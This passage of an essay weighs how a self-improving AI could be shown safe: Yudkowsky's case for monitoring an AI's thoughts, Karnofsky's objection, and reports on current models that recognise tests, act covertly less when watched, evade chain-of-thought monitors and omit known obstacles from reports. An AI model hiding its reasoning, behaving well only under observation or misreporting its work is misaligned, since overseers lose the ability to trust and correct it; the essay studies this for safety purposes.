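Programmers could get around this by reading the AI's thoughts as well as watching what it does. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to support such monitoring. If all we know about a future version of the AI is that it thinks it should hide its thoughts, it is more likely to have gone wrong than to have found a good reason. The present AI should therefore help to build safeguards that its future self can't defeat, such as a "poor man's flight recorder". He thought these should block even justified hiding, because a safeguard that made exceptions whenever the future AI felt justified would fail when the AI was mistaken. This argument should persuade an AI that is Friendly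 now, but one that is already deceptive would have no reason to cooperate.

### The missing human trials

In medicine, researchers can compare a new treatment with an old one. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver trouble, the researchers could conclude that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a population even without the drug. To tell whether the drug had caused any cases they found, they included a control group of similar size and a larger one from another period.

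A human start has never been tested, because nobody has been uploaded and enhanced or has held anything like the power of the Transition Guide, so its failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

If a test showed that the AI's risk of failure was below 1%, that risk couldn't exceed the human risk by more than one percentage point, however good the human start would have been. Programmers who accepted that margin could meet the risk clause without testing any humans. They would still know nothing about quality, because an AI can avoid failure by attempting very little.

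When a study has no control group, researchers sometimes compare its results with those of other studies. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a 2026 study of a device for seriously ill patients, used published rates this way, though the researchers warned that this was not a direct comparison. A seed AI could similarly be compared with past human rulers, but the match would be far worse, since every ruler so far has needed other people's help.

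Programmers could instead put a few hundred people through the same simulated dilemmas as the AI. This would be cheap and worth doing, but it would measure how people behave in a simulation, which may differ from how they behave when the stakes are real. Most of the Swiss students in the leadership experiment broke their own stated standard once they had real money to divide.

### Karnofsky's objection and the replies

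Holden Karnofsky thought no amount of checking could replace experience. In his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, he imagined that its researchers had a formal argument that their AI was Friendly, believed the argument was airtight, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if they then switched the AI on.

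He conceded that he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who compared Friendly AI with cryptography. Cryptographers have often thought they had proved a scheme secure, then found that the proof was wrong or that they had defined security badly. They still make such mistakes after decades of practice, and builders of a seed AI would not have decades to practice.

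Karnofsky thought this comparison understated the danger. The programmers might specify exactly the values they intended without foreseeing that those values would lead to catastrophe. Or the AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that no test before launch would reveal, because it appeared only after the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. He called the launch "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", and thought complex plans usually fail without feedback.

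A 90% chance of at least one error is easy to reach if the theory has many parts. If it rests on 22 independent assumptions and the programmers have a 90% chance of being right about each, they have about a 10% chance of being right about all of them. If they have a 99% chance on each, their chance of being right about all of them rises to about 80%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how reliable careful people can be when they can't try anything out, and whether the AI could recover from their mistakes.

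In the LessWrong discussion of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, one participant answered that a dedicated team might fail, but that without a serious attempt at Friendliness an unFriendly AI was almost certain. This is a good reason to do the research but not a reason to launch the result, and Karnofsky had already granted that the research could reduce the risk somewhat. He preferred "tool" AI, which would give people information and leave them to act on it, so they could check its advice before relying on it.

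Another participant asked, "Who ever said not to test?" Yudkowsky did propose many tests in the 2001 text. But Karnofsky wanted to test the theory's main prediction, how a superintelligence with these goals would treat the world, and programmers can test that only by launching one.

A third participant expected that, before any seed AI, there would be several generations of AIs that were much better than people at formal reasoning but did not improve themselves. People could learn from these systems and use them to check proofs. He claimed only that this would lower the risk. So far, events have roughly followed the order he expected.

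Yudkowsky replied separately that human values are complicated but not infinitely so. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something. He also said that a proof of stable self-modification was meant to give the AI a chance of working, not to guarantee safety, and that an AI without one was certain to fail.

He was right that Karnofsky's 90% estimate had little basis. But anyone who claims a guarantee needs evidence that the risk is low, and showing that a high estimate is a guess doesn't provide any.

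### Tests of current models

Developers now get some of the feedback Karnofsky wanted, from systems much weaker than a seed AI. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company uses fixed sets of tests, monitors its models during training and deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. It also simulates deployment, which should help when a model acts differently in tests than in ordinary use.

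AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly against their instructions. During one training run, the share of cases in which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found that models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested, so some of the measured improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

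The problem has grown since then. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a commentary on Google's safety report, notes that Google's newest model is much more aware of tests than its predecessor, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. In one recorded thought, the model rejected a trick because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A single thought proves little, but a model that behaved well only to avoid exposure would have no reason to continue once nobody could expose it.

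Developers also read a model's chain of thought, which is what it writes to itself while it works. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's own report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors in some of them. It scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work.

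Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. This is plausible but hard to confirm, since nobody knows what the scores would be if the model couldn't recognise the tests. He also reports that Google's model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning, but does worse on hard tasks when it does. This is more encouraging, because as long as a model has to write down its reasoning to do something difficult, people have a chance of catching a difficult and harmful plan.

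Auditors can measure their own skill by looking for faults that somebody else has planted. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, all with access to the model's internal workings and training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. Programmers might be in the fourth team's position if a seed AI had rewritten itself into a form they couldn't read.

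Tests can still stop a bad launch. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. One serious failure is enough to justify such a decision, but hundreds of clean tests only lower the upper bound on the risk. If a developer tests enough flawed versions, one will probably pass by luck, as happened to the company that tested too many bad advertising policies.

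### Comparing models with people in the same job

Developers often compare their models' abilities with those of people. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judges the model to be far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an exercise with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which graders estimated that specialists would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without it.

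Safety comparisons are usually between models. For instance, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, tested without its usual extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In its summary, Anthropic calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" and refers to a separate risk report for the reasons. That report serves much the same purpose as a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

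Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but complains that the company collects a great deal of data and then decides on "vibes" whether a model has crossed a line. A rating of "low" can't be compared with a human start unless someone rates the humans too.

For ordinary programming jobs, a company could give the same tasks to hired programmers and to a model, with the same access and the same forbidden shortcuts, and count how many programmers and how many of the model's runs cheated. Suppose 3% of the programmers and 1% of the runs did. With 300 programmers and 300 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 0.2 points in the programmers' favour to 4.2 points in the model's, so the model might be no better. With 1,000 of each, it would run from 0.8 to 3.2 points in the model's favour.

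Self-driving cars have already been compared with human drivers. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles with about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They could make the comparison because people drive the same streets, police and insurers record the crashes, and the company can correct a fault after an accident and send the cars out again.
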